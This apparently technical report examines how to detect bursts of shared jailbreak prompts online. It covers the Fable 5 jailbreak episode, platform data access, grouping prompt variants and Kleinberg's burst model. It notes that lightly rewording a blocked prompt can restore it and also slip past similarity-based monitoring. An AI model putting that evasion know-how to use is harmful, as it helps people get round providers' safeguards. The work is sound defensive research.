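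Events can move quickly. Users got around Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks within days of its release on 9 June 2026, according to the Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). On 12 June the US government issued a directive barring non-US citizens from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The whole sequence took three days, so a monitor who checked the counts once a day would have had three chances to raise an alarm.

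A release therefore tends to make bursts start earlier, and it can cause bursts in many families at once. This is partly an inference, since the Fable 5 case shows how fast people attacked a new model but not how many prompts they shared. Rumours respond to events too. Vosoughi and colleagues found clear increases in false political rumours around the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections. Release dates are public, so a monitor can expect more posts on those days, but it needs a way to separate general excitement from the spread of one dangerous prompt.

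### Some people publish for the attention

The argument about secrecy assumes that people who have a jailbreak prompt want to keep using it. Many seem not to, since they posted their prompts on Reddit forums that anyone, including OpenAI's staff, could read. Someone who wants recognition may even welcome a patch as proof that the jailbreak worked, and has a reason not to wait, because somebody else may publish first.

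Pliny's post about Fable 5 fits this description, since it appeared within days of the release and drew wide attention. Vosoughi and colleagues describe a similar reward for sharing news, since passing on something new marks a person as "in the know". A prompt published for this reason should spread much like a rumour, with an early and visible burst. These prompts are also the ones the most people can easily find. Burst detection may therefore work reasonably well for jailbreaks that people publish for fame, even if it misses those that a few skilled attackers keep to themselves.

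But a person can become famous for a jailbreak without releasing it. In July 2026, the announcement of a general-purpose jailbreak drew a lot of discussion even though its text was not public. A monitor counting copies of the prompt would have found none. If the monitor had added discussion to the same count, they would have seen a large burst but had no prompt to test and no way to tell whether the claim was true.

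Researchers may more often announce a jailbreak but withhold the prompt. Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July, and AI Safety Newsletter attributes the government's restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak. Researchers who publish a working prompt now have to consider that everyone, including themselves, could lose access to the model. A burst of talk about a withheld jailbreak gives the provider a reason to contact the person who announced it, but it isn't evidence that anyone else is using the prompt.

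## Collecting posts and grouping copies of a prompt

Before counting a prompt's copies, a monitor has to collect the posts that contain them and decide which texts are versions of the same prompt. Platforms limit collection through their prices and terms, which differ for companies and universities. Grouping depends on similarity measures, which people can defeat by editing a prompt, often without meaning to.

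### Buying posts from X

Academic researchers could once collect Twitter posts for free through its API, an interface that lets software request data. Twitter ended this free access in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on data access, which found that researchers still face significant barriers.

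X now charges for each post a monitor collects. In July 2026, it listed prices of half a cent per post and one cent per user profile. X also caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month. Collecting that many, about 100,000 a day, would cost $15,000 a month. Collecting every hour costs little more than collecting once a day, because X normally charges for the same post only once a day.

Buying counts of matching posts is cheaper than buying the posts themselves. X charges half a cent per request for the number of recent posts that match a search, so checking 400 prompt families every hour would cost $1,440 in a 30-day month. But a search finds only posts that contain the search terms, so this works only when most versions of a prompt keep the same phrase.

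Getting X's permission may be harder than paying for access. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that X intends the pay-per-use plan for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, and that commercial users still need an Enterprise plan. X's *Developer Policy* also forbids publishing research or offering services that identify content in breach of X's policies, unless X agrees in writing. X's terms forbid jailbreaking, so a public warning system may need that agreement, though it is less clear whether a prompt aimed at another company's model breaks X's policies.

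X's *Restricted use cases* prohibits surveillance and user tracking, but allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. Daily counts for each prompt family would probably qualify, but following the accounts whose earlier prompts spread widely probably would not.

Developers must also delete stored posts that have disappeared from X, including those that X has suspended. If X removes posts that share jailbreaks, the monitor loses the texts it needs to recognise later copies.

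X tells developers to use only its official API, which rules out scraping (copying posts from the website with software). CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the 2026 terms for ordinary users keep earlier penalties for scraping, which the Knight First Amendment Institute said would "stifle independent research".

### Access under the Digital Services Act

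The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers another way to get data. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that about 10% of the EU's population visits them each month. X was already designated, and the Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

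*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data from platforms. They can ask a platform directly for public data, or apply to a national regulator for vetting and request data that the platform restricts. A system that counts public posts needs only public data, and Article 40 calls for real-time access to it where technically possible.

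Vetted access has been slow to start. On 29 October 2025, the Belgian media regulator Medienrat (2025) announced that regulators were about to assess the first applications. Almost seven months later, regulators and platforms met to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At that pace, vetted access could supply past data for testing a burst detector, but it would be too slow for daily warnings.

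AI companies can't use vetted access themselves. The conditions include belonging to an independent scientific institution and having no commercial ties, according to *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025) from the Polish regulator UKE.

An independent researcher who finds a dangerous prompt this way may not be allowed to share it. In its developer agreement, X (2025) limits data obtained under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to research on systemic risks in the EU. Researchers may not share the data with anyone outside their approved application, except with regulators and others the act permits, or where the law requires disclosure. Taken literally, these terms bar a researcher from sending the prompt to the provider whose model it attacks.

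A provider that buys posts from X could read a jailbreak prompt but could not train its main model on it, because the same agreement forbids using X's content to train or fine-tune a foundation model. It is unclear whether the ban also covers a small separate filter.

Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because it now includes search functions. The designation may let researchers get records of use that outsiders otherwise can't see. But because it covers ChatGPT as a search engine, researchers may have no right to data about conversations that involve no search.

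### Watching invitation-only groups

Platforms that the Commission hasn't designated have no duty under Article 40, and Discord, Telegram and GitHub were not among the August additions. Anyone can read a public Telegram channel or GitHub repository, but the platform's terms may not allow copying in bulk.

Reading a Discord server requires an invitation, but a collection that left Discord out would miss many jailbreak prompts. Discord supplied a third of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 and 43% of those that Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) describe in *PrompTrend*, a study of a system that collects jailbreaks from online communities.

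Both teams' ethics boards waived full review on the grounds that the researchers used only publicly available data. This is questionable for Discord, which Shen and colleagues themselves describe as a private platform where people exchange confidential information. Anyone with the link could join these servers, but the members who wanted prompts kept off public sites plainly did not expect a stranger to copy and store their posts.

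Monitoring also affects people who share nothing harmful. On the server that supplied the most posts to the study, 153 of the 259 accounts that shared prompts never shared a jailbreak.

A monitor can reduce the intrusion on privacy by collecting less. Shen and colleagues took posts only from channels for collecting prompts, reported their results in aggregate and did not try to identify anyone. Gasmi and colleagues replaced each account name with its own fixed code, which hides the name but still shows when two posts come from the same account.

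Such codes give limited protection. Unless the procedure includes a secret key, anyone who suspects a particular account can run its name through the same procedure and compare the result with the stored code. A monitor could discard names and keep only texts and times, but it could not then tell twenty people posting a prompt once each from one person posting it twenty times.

### How copied texts change

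News quotations were among the first copied texts that researchers tracked on a large scale. *Rhythms of Information Flow through Networks* (Leskovec, 2011) explains the method that Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg published in 2009. They took quoted phrases of at least four words that appeared at least ten times, and linked each phrase to longer ones that contained it, allowing for small differences.

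A short phrase may fit inside several unrelated longer ones, so the method removes links until each group leads to a single longest phrase, and tries to keep the total weight of the removed links as low as possible. Finding the best solution is too slow for large collections, but approximate methods worked well and produced about 35,000 groups. The method suits prompts that people shorten, because the remaining text still appears in the full prompt.

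Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, studied a closer parallel to prompt sharing. They followed 4,087 widely copied texts on Facebook between April 2009 and October 2011, when the site had no share button, so people had to copy and paste.

In the main example from Adamic and colleagues, a message about health care, 89% of the copies were exact and 11% contained a new edit. If each copy has an 11% chance of being edited, a text copied ten times in a row has a 31% chance of arriving unchanged. They also found that texts typically drifted further from the original with each step.

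Most versions of a text were rare. The number of copies of each version roughly fit a model in which every copy is equally likely to be copied again, whatever its wording. When edits are rare, the model predicts that a share 1/(y(y + 1)) of the versions will have exactly y copies. Half of the versions then appear once, a sixth appear twice, and one in 100 has at least 100 copies. A monitor who looks only for exact matches would treat the half that appear once as unrelated texts.

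Edits were most common at the beginning and end of a prompt, where people miss a few words when selecting text or add their own after pasting. A four-word phrase from the middle of the most popular version appeared in 70.2% of the other versions on average, compared with 59.3% for the first four words and 50.3% for the last four. A monitor who buys search counts from X should therefore search for a phrase from the middle.

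Only a few of the Facebook texts changed in more than half of their copies, and these generally asked people to add something personal, such as a child's birth weight. General-purpose jailbreaks may also change in most copies, because each user inserts a different request. If the monitor can separate the exploit from the request, it makes sense to compare only the exploit.

People occasionally combined two texts. For example, somebody pasted a message against bullying together with one about a sick child, and people made more than 10,000 exact copies of the result. A combined text resembles both originals, so a monitor can put all three in one family.

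### Comparing prompts by edit distance

Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. To get a similarity score, researchers commonly divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. Two 3,000-character prompts that are 600 edits apart have a similarity of 0.8.

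Shen and colleagues scored the similarity of every pair of their jailbreak prompts and linked the pairs that scored above 0.5. This linked about 4,500 of roughly 986,000 pairs (0.457%). They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the linked prompts into families.

Louvain begins with each prompt in its own group. It moves prompts one at a time into whichever neighbouring group most improves a score called modularity, then treats each group as a single item and repeats the process until the score stops rising. Modularity compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would put there:

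Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups, where L is the number of links inside a group, d is the number of link ends attached to the group's members, and m is the number of links in the whole network. In a weighted network, link weights replace the counts. Ten equal groups with no links between them would score 0.9.

Louvain is safer than putting every linked pair in the same family. If a combined prompt resembles two otherwise unrelated families, that method would merge them, while Louvain can keep them apart because so few links join them.

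Shen and colleagues found 131 families, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140, so the choice of algorithm mattered little. The threshold, which they chose by looking at the distribution of similarity scores, could matter more. A high modularity shows that the prompts in a family resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, but it doesn't prove that they descend from one text.

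Edit distance works well for scattered changes but poorly when a message contains extra text. If someone posts a 3,000-character prompt inside a 7,000-character message, the similarity can't exceed 0.43, so the monitor has to extract the prompt first. Comparing every pair is also slow, because ten times as many prompts means a hundred times as many pairs, and each comparison of two 3,000-character texts takes about 9 million steps with the standard method.

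### Shingles and MinHash

A faster method splits each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words. A 550-word prompt has 546 five-word shingles, because one can start at any word except the last four. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose somebody changes ten words scattered through the prompt, and no shingle occurs twice. Each change alters five shingles, so 50 change and 496 stay the same. Together, the two versions contain 596 different shingles, so their similarity is 496/596, or about 0.83.

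MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing the full lists. A hash function gives each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle, and the monitor keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because every shingle in the combined list is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two texts' numbers match only if both texts contain that shingle. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.

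The monitor then divides each signature into 20 bands of five numbers (five "rows") and treats two texts as a possible match if they agree on all five numbers in at least one band. An index can find these matches without comparing every pair. If the similarity is s, the chance of a match is:

P = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

The method fails to match the prompt with ten changed words about once in 27,000 attempts. The chance of a match drops as similarity falls, from 80% at a similarity of 0.6 to 47% at 0.5 and 19% at 0.4.

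If somebody changes every sixth word, 91 words change, about 17% of the total, and only one intact shingle remains in each gap between changes. The two versions then share 91 of 1,001 shingles, a similarity of about 0.09, and the chance of a match is about one in 8,000. If the new words are about as long as the old ones, the edit-distance similarity is still above 0.8, so the method that Shen and colleagues used would easily link the two versions.

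Much lighter editing can also prevent a MinHash match, so the edits that make a blocked prompt work again can also hide it from the monitor. In Shen and colleagues' tests, rewording 10% of a prompt was enough to restore the effectiveness of some blocked prompts. If 55 changes are spaced evenly through a 550-word prompt, the similarity falls to about 0.34 and the chance of a match to 8%.

Different settings can catch more copies, but they also match more unrelated prompts. With 50 bands of two numbers, the same pair matches 99.8% of the time. But two unrelated prompts that share 5% of their shingles, perhaps because of stock phrases, would match 12% of the time, and the monitor would have to check all of these pairs by a slower method.

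### Embeddings and harmless role-play

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words. Researchers usually compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

Gasmi and colleagues wanted one example of each prompt for testing, so they removed near-duplicates using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85, which reduced 312 collected files to 198 distinct prompts. A burst detector needs the near-duplicates and their posting times, so it has to group them into families instead.

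The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85 aren't comparable because they apply to different measures. Adamic and colleagues compared counts of four-word shingles by cosine similarity and started a new group only when a text scored below 0.2 against every existing group. A monitor has to choose a threshold for each method by testing it on prompts grouped by hand.

Embeddings can match a thoroughly reworded prompt to its original, but they can also wrongly match different prompts on the same subject. When Shen and colleagues mapped their collection using embeddings, most jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary prompts about games and stories. Many of those ordinary prompts ask ChatGPT to play a character, as jailbreak prompts often do.

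The collection contained 13,735 harmless prompts, almost ten for every jailbreak, so even a low rate of false matches matters. A method that put 5% of the harmless prompts into jailbreak families would add 687 false copies, almost half the number of real ones.

People can tell the two apart much more reliably. Three reviewers independently labelled 400 of the prompts, and their agreement score was 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement. A monitor could therefore use embeddings to find candidates and have a person check a sample from each family before trusting that family's count.

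### How grouping errors distort the counts

Splitting a family makes its bursts harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose a family normally gets two copies a day and suddenly gets 20. If copies arrive independently, chance alone would practically never produce such a day. But if the monitor has split the family into five equal parts, each part goes from an average of 0.4 copies a day to four, and a part gets at least four by chance about one day in 1,300. A monitor who has split 400 families this way is watching 2,000 parts and should expect one or two of them to reach four copies by chance each day.

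Splitting can also cause false alarms. If the monitor assigns an edited version of an old jailbreak to a new family, the first few copies look like the sudden arrival of a new jailbreak.

Merging families hides small bursts inside large counts. If a new jailbreak prompt with 15 copies a day is grouped with role-play prompts that total 300 a day, the count rises by only 5%, which is less than the normal daily variation. The monitor may also test one prompt from the merged group, find that it is harmless and dismiss the rest.

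For early warning, merging a new jailbreak with a large harmless group is probably a worse mistake than splitting its copies across several small families. Someone can notice that small families whose counts rise together look alike and combine them, but nobody has a reason to look for a prompt hidden in a large group. It is sensible to count small, strictly matched families and also total the counts of families that resemble each other.

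### Screenshots, links and translations

Some copies are screenshots, which the monitor can compare only after optical character recognition software converts them to text. Shen and colleagues included an existing dataset of 50 prompts that other researchers had extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit, but none was a jailbreak. Grouping should tolerate some misread words. If the software gets one word in 50 wrong, a 550-word prompt will have 11 errors, which is about as damaging as the ten edits in the MinHash example.

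A cropped screenshot is harder to match. An image showing half the prompt has a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5 with the full text, even if the software reads every word correctly, so MinHash would miss it about half the time. The software would find it by checking whether the full prompt contains the shorter text, as Leskovec and colleagues did with quotations.

When a post contains only a link, the monitor has to open the page and group the post by the text found there. The monitor should save that text at the first visit because the page's owner may later edit or delete it. After an edit, two posts with the same link might point to different prompts.

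Edit distance and shingles both fail to match translations, since a prompt in Russian shares almost no words with its English original. An embedding model trained on several languages may still place the two close together. Translating everything into English first also helps, but two translations of the same text often use different words, so many of their five-word shingles don't match.

Translations are worth linking to the original but counting separately, because copies in a new language could show that the prompt has reached a new group of users. In a combined count, a prompt's first ten copies in Portuguese might go unnoticed if it already gets 40 copies a day in English.

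## Kleinberg's burst model applied to prompt counts

Once a monitor has sorted copies into prompt families, it must decide when a family's posts amount to a burst. The simplest rule, a threshold such as more than five posts in a day, splits long bursts and reports spurious short ones because daily counts fluctuate. Kleinberg's 2002 model reduces both problems by assigning a penalty to every move from quiet to burst, then finding the sequence of quiet and burst periods with the lowest total penalty over the whole record.

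### Gaps between posts

The original version works on the gaps between messages. Kleinberg treats the source of the messages as always being in one of a series of states, numbered from 0 upwards, with messages arriving faster in each state than in the one below. If the record has n gaps and covers a time T, the average rate n/T serves as the baseline rate, in state 0. The rate in state i is:

αᵢ = (n/T) × sⁱ

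The user chooses s, which must be above 1. With s = 2, messages arrive twice as fast in state 1 as in state 0, and four times as fast in state 2.

Within a state, gaps vary at random and follow an exponential distribution, so a gap of length x has probability density αe^(−αx). The cost of a gap is minus the natural logarithm of this density:

cost of gap x in state i = αᵢx − ln αᵢ

A gap therefore has the smallest penalty in the state that makes it most likely. Moving up adds a penalty of γ ln n per level, where γ is a second number the user chooses, and moving down adds none.

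Suppose a prompt family has 31 posts in 30 days, which gives 30 gaps and a baseline rate of one post a day. With s = 2, a gap of 2.4 hours (0.1 days) has a penalty of 0.1 in state 0 and −0.49 in state 1, so state 1 reduces the total penalty by 0.59. With γ = 1, moving up to state 1 adds a penalty of ln 30, or 3.4. Five 2.4-hour gaps in a row reduce the total by just under 3.0, which is too little to offset the move, but six reduce it by 3.6 and make a burst. Any gap longer than about 17 hours has a lower penalty in state 0 and counts against a burst.

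Even with only two states, 30 gaps allow about a billion different sequences of states. Dynamic programming finds the cheapest without trying them all. After each gap, the program keeps only the lowest cost of reaching each state:

Cⱼ(t) = cost of gap t in state j + the minimum over ℓ of [Cℓ(t − 1) + cost of moving from ℓ to j]

The program needs about 120 additions for two states and 30 gaps. It then picks the final state with the lower total and traces its path backwards. Kleinberg proved that a finite number of states always suffices, and he never needed more than 25.

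The method fails if two posts have the same time stamp, because the likelihood of a zero gap grows without limit as the rate increases. *Discovering bursts revisited* (Tatti, 2019) avoids this problem in a set of crime records by adding a minute to every gap.

### Bursts within bursts

Kleinberg defines a burst of intensity j as an unbroken stretch in state j or higher. Each burst of intensity 2 therefore lies inside a burst of intensity 1, and the bursts form a tree. Kleinberg tried this on four years of personal e-mail, including all the messages with the word "prelim", Cornell's term for a mid-course exam. The model found one long burst for each of three courses, with two shorter, more intense bursts inside it around the two exams.

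For a prompt family, the outer burst might cover the weeks when people are passing a prompt around, and an inner burst might cover the two days after a popular account posts it. A monitor could record outer bursts and raise alarms only for inner ones. Free software already lists bursts by level. Binder's *kleinberg {bursts}* describes an R package that dates each burst from the event before the change of state, so the burst includes the first unusually short gap.

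### Daily counts

A monitor who buys daily counts from a platform doesn't know the gaps. Kleinberg wrote a second version for material that arrives in batches, such as the papers at a yearly conference, and PyPI's *burst detection* offers it as a Python package. On day t, a forum has dₜ posts, of which rₜ belong to the prompt family. The baseline is now a share of posts, p₀, which Kleinberg sets to the family's share of all posts in the record. The share in a burst is p₁ = s·p₀. The cost of a day in state i is minus the logarithm of a binomial probability:

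σ(i, r, d) = −ln[C(d, r) × pᵢʳ × (1 − pᵢ)ᵈ⁻ʳ]

C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r posts out of d. It is the same in both states, so it cancels when the monitor subtracts one cost from the other to get the day's gain:

σ(0, r, d) − σ(1, r, d) = r ln s − (d − r) ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)]

Each post from the family raises the gain, and every other post on the forum lowers it slightly. A burst's weight is the sum of the gains over its days, and Kleinberg ranks bursts by weight. The penalty for moving up is still γ ln n, but n is now the number of days.

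### A worked example

Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, and in earlier weeks an average of two a day were copies from one prompt family. The monitor fixes the baseline at p₀ = 0.002 and sets s = 3, so the burst share is 0.006, or six posts a day. With γ = 1 and a record of 30 days, the penalty for entering a burst is 3.4. The gain from a day with r copies is about 1.10r − 4.02.

The break-even is 3.6 copies, so four is the lowest daily count that favours a burst. An ordinary day with two copies has a gain of −1.8. If seven, nine and six copies then appear on three successive days, the gains are 3.7, 5.9 and 2.6. Their sum, the weight, is 12.2, which is well above the entry cost, so the three days form a burst. A single day with six copies is not a burst because its gain of 2.6 is below the entry cost, but a single day with seven copies is.

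The penalty for entering a burst also keeps a brief lull from splitting it. Suppose the daily counts are seven, nine, three and six. Staying in the burst on the day with three copies adds 0.7 to the path's total penalty, but leaving and re-entering would add 3.4, so the path with the lowest total stays in the burst for all four days. Kleinberg contrasts this with a threshold method by Swan, Allan and Jensen, which split long intervals at brief lulls and needed extra rules to rejoin the pieces.

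### Choosing s and γ

Raising γ makes every burst harder to enter, while raising s tunes the model to sharper rises. The table uses the same forum and baseline as the example, and we assume that the monitor runs the model each evening on the counts so far.

| s | γ | Cost of entering a burst | Copies needed for a one-day burst | Detects 7, 9, 6 on | Detects a steady four copies a day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
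| 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 | day 1 | 5 days |
| 3 | 1 | 3.4 | 7 | day 1 | 9 days |
| 3 | 2 | 6.8 | 10 | day 2 | 18 days |
| 2 | 1 | 3.4 | 8 | day 2 | 5 days |
| 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 8 | day 2 | never |

With s = 3, halving γ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the number of copies needed to trigger an alarm in one day from seven to six. If copies arrive independently at an average of two a day, seven or more appear by chance on about one day in 220, and six or more on about one day in 60. The monitor would therefore catch weaker bursts but produce nearly four times as many one-day false alarms. Doubling γ from 1 to 2 raises the threshold to ten copies. Ten or more appear by chance on only about one day in 22,000, so this almost eliminates one-day false alarms, but it delays the alarm in the example by a day.

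A low value of s suits a mild, lasting rise, and a high value suits a steep one. With s = 5 and a base rate of two copies a day, the burst state has a rate of ten copies a day, so a family that doubles to four and stays there never counts as bursting. Kleinberg saw the same effect in two centuries of State of the Union addresses, where small values of s often gave bursts that lasted decades, and values of 8 or 16 were better at picking out events on a scale of five to ten years.

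Researchers often use standard settings. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) set the scaling parameter s to 2 and γ to 1, then kept only the terms with the heaviest bursts. *Self-organization on social media* used the same settings for 3,000 keywords on Twitter. Both studies analyzed finished records, where a day's delay does no harm, so their choices are weak guidance for a warning system. Operators of such a system would do better to replay the histories of prompt families that spread widely and pick the settings that detect them early with a tolerable number of false alarms.

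### When the whole forum grows

Suppose the forum in the example triples to 3,000 posts a day, and the family's copies rise from two a day to six. A monitor who counted only copies would report a burst on the second day. In the batch version, six copies out of 3,000 posts are still 0.2%, and each day has a gain of −5.4. This matters because jailbreak forums can grow quickly, as r/ChatGPTJailbreak did before Reddit banned it.

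Dividing by total volume can also mislead. If the forum's other members go on holiday and the total falls to 300 posts a day, the usual two copies have a gain of 1.0, and after four such days the burst model reports a burst even though copying hasn't increased. Missing a real increase is more dangerous. When a new AI model comes out, all posting on the forum may triple, including copies of a prompt that works on it. The prompt's share then stays the same even though three times as many people post it. It therefore makes sense to run the burst model on shares and monitor the plain counts too.

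The total is also sometimes hard to get on social media, so *Identifying Event-related Bursts via Social Media Activities* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2012) replaced the binomial distribution with a Poisson distribution, which needs only an expected count. With an expected count of two and s = 3, the gain becomes 1.10r − 4, almost the same as before, but the model no longer corrects for forum growth.

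They also gave each hour of the day its own expected count, since people post more at some hours than at others. Without this adjustment, a monitor who counts by the hour would find a burst every evening. *Self-organization on social media* reports such daily bursts for the word "school".

### Running the model on live data

Kleinberg built the model to analyze a complete record, but a monitor has only the record so far. This affects several things, including the date of the burst. Suppose the family in the example goes from two copies a day to five, and stays there for three days. Each day adds 1.5, so the total passes 3.4 only on the third day, and a monitor can't detect the burst before then. With the complete record, the model dates the burst from the first day. A study that treated this start date as the time of the alarm would overstate the detector's lead time by two days.

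Live results can also change as new counts arrive. With daily counts of seven, nine, three and six, a monitor who runs the model on the third evening finds that the burst has ended, but one who reruns it on the fourth evening finds that it never stopped. A monitor should therefore wait a few days before treating a burst as over.

The entry cost also drifts, rising with the length of the record. After a year of daily counts it would rise from 3.4 to 5.9, and a one-day burst would need nine copies instead of seven. The monitor can avoid this by fixing n at 30. A Python version on GitHub lets users fix n and T, which its documentation says is necessary for comparing bursts in different records. Comparing prompt families of different ages also requires fixing both values.

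Tatti shows that the model's work grows only in proportion to the number of events times the number of states, so speed is not much of an obstacle. Earlier, He and Parker (2010) had argued in *Topic Dynamics* that the model can require too much computation for large collections or live streams. Once the baseline is fixed, a monitor who wants only the current state needs to store only one number per state, or 800 numbers for 400 families with two states each. With two states, the method is closely related to CUSUM, an older technique that tracks a running total.

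### Setting the baseline

In a finished record, Kleinberg's baseline is the average over the whole period, including the bursts. Ge, Ji and colleagues (2016) say in *Aligning Coordinated Text Streams through Burst Information Network Construction and Decipherment* that most burst detectors similarly compare a word's current share with its overall share. A long burst raises the average and can go undetected as a result. If the family has two copies a day for 15 days and then six a day for 15 days, the average is four. With s = 3, a day then needs at least eight copies to favour a burst, so the model finds none. With the baseline fixed at two from earlier weeks, the 15 days at six copies form a burst with a weight of 39.

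Tatti tested this on artificial records of 500 gaps, each with one stretch in which events came twice as fast. Tatti's method tries many baseline rates instead of using the average, runs the dynamic program for each, and keeps the rate with the lowest cost. Its bursts were closer to the true ones than those found using the average, especially when the burst was long. In very short records, the two methods did equally badly, mislabelling 20–25% of the gaps, because there were too few events to outweigh the cost of entering a burst. Fitting the baseline therefore doesn't solve the problem for a family that is only a few days old.

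Calculating the baseline from earlier weeks keeps a new burst out of it, but the monitor has to update it at some point. A monitor who uses the previous four weeks will miss slow growth. If copies double every four weeks, the latest count is only about 1.4 times the four-week average, and with s = 3 a day has to reach about 1.8 times the baseline before it counts towards a burst. After 12 weeks there would be eight times as many copies, and chance variation aside, the model would not have raised an alarm. Comparing each month with the same fixed month earlier in the year would reveal this growth.

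For a new family, the monitor has to borrow a baseline from other families, since the formula doesn't work with a baseline of zero. On a forum with 1,000 posts a day, the choice of baseline makes little difference to detecting a sudden burst. With a baseline of one copy a day, five copies on one day are enough for an alarm, and with one copy every ten days, four are enough. But with the lower baseline, a family that settles at a harmless one copy a day would count as a burst from the fourth day until the monitor gave it a baseline of its own.

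### A test on Twitter

Zhao and colleagues compared the model with simpler detectors on about 200 million tweets from the second half of 2009. They chose 17 search terms, such as "earthquake" and "Nobel Prize", and two graduate students marked the periods when a real event had caused a surge. They gave each method an F-score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of real bursts the method found.

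Kleinberg's model scored 0.396 on all tweets and 0.489 on retweets alone. A threshold of 1.5 times the average scored below 0.2 on both. A peak-finding method scored slightly higher than Kleinberg's model on all tweets (0.410) but lower on retweets. The researchers' own method, which judges the smoothness of a burst over four hours instead of two, scored 0.545 on all tweets. They tuned the settings on the same 17 searches they used for scoring, so all the tuned methods would probably do worse on new searches.

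The comparison supports using a model that penalizes entering the burst state instead of a simple threshold. The scores don't carry over to jailbreak prompts, because Zhao and colleagues counted a burst as false unless an outside event had caused it. One of their false bursts came from people repeatedly retweeting a message about the film *Eclipse*, but a jailbreak monitor needs to detect many people copying the same text.

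Automated accounts advertising Amazon deals caused another false burst, which would be a false alarm for either purpose. *Self-organization on social media* reduced the effect of such accounts by counting how many distinct users posted each word instead of how many tweets contained it. *Cross Event Detection and Topic Evolution Mining in cross events* (2026), which scores each time window against a binomial expectation, gives more weight to phrases that many different users post. Counting users instead of tweets made little difference for the large topics in the Twitter test, because the two hourly counts were almost perfectly correlated. It matters more for a prompt family with two copies a day, where one account can create a burst by posting the text in seven channels.

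A burst also doesn't show what caused it. Ge and colleagues found four bursts in 2010 for the Chinese word for "Williams". Two were about the tennis player Serena Williams and two were about Prince William. Grouping prompts by their text largely prevents such mix-ups when the prompts are copies, but a monitor who counts mentions of a prompt by name would face them often, since DAN is also a common first name.

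### Copies that lead to other copies

Within each state, Kleinberg assumes that one message has no effect on when the next arrives. This assumption draws the most serious criticism of the model, because when people share prompts, one copy often leads directly to another. *Self-organization on social media* makes the same assumption about tweets, even though it later separates bursts that spread by word of mouth from those caused by outside events. Zhao, Lui and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking Triadic Cardinality Distributions for Burst Detection in Social Activity Streams*, base a detector on influence between users. They look for users who post something after an account they follow has posted it, a pattern they expect to be rare among automated accounts. Their method requires records of who follows whom, which most forums don't have.

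Dependence between copies makes counts on ordinary days vary more than they would under the model. If a family averages two copies a day and the copies arrive independently, the count reaches seven or more on about one day in 220. If everyone who posts it does so in two channels at once, so that copies arrive in pairs, the count reaches seven on about one day in 53. With groups of four, it does so on about one day in 11. The average is the same in all three cases, and nothing is spreading more than usual.

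A burst's weight is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A weight of 12.2 means that the counts are about 200,000 times as likely at the burst rate as at the baseline rate, but only if the copies are independent. The weight is still useful for ranking bursts, though a monitor shouldn't convert it into a probability.

The model can still be useful despite this objection, because its burst state allows for periods when copying leads to more copying. But a large cascade is hard to tell from the small ones that happen every week. Self-exciting models, in which each post raises the chance of further posts, represent the effect of copying directly. A simpler remedy is to measure how much a family's count varies on quiet days and raise γ until few of those days trigger an alarm.

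Kleinberg also checked his bursts against chance by shuffling the messages at random among the existing arrival times, which keeps the total traffic the same but breaks the link between content and time. In his e-mail, the bursts for all words had a total weight of 369,980, against an average of 25,141 in 100 shuffled versions. A monitor could shuffle a forum's posts in the same way to find how heavy a burst must be before it rarely occurs by chance. But shuffling also breaks up small clusters of copies, so the clusters in the real record would look more significant than they are.

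He and Parker raise a related objection from medical publishing. The number of papers there often rises steadily instead of varying at random around a fixed rate, so Kleinberg's model tends to find stronger bursts in recent years. Their alternative, borrowed from stock-market analysis, subtracts a long-term moving average of the counts from a short-term one and reports a burst while the difference is above its own recent average. It therefore responds to acceleration, which is attractive for early warning. For papers on melanoma that mention the gene VEGF, it found a burst starting in 1993, while an earlier study using Kleinberg's model found one starting in 2000.

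He and Parker believe their dates fit the counts better, but they had no independent record of when the burst began, and the earlier study may have gathered its data differently. Their method also splits bursts into more pieces. For the word "parallel" in the titles of database papers, Kleinberg's model found one burst from 1989 to 1996, and theirs found four in the same years. A monitor who used their method for prompts might learn of a spreading jailbreak sooner, but would also have to work out that four alarms were about the same jailbreak.

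## Raising alarms in real time

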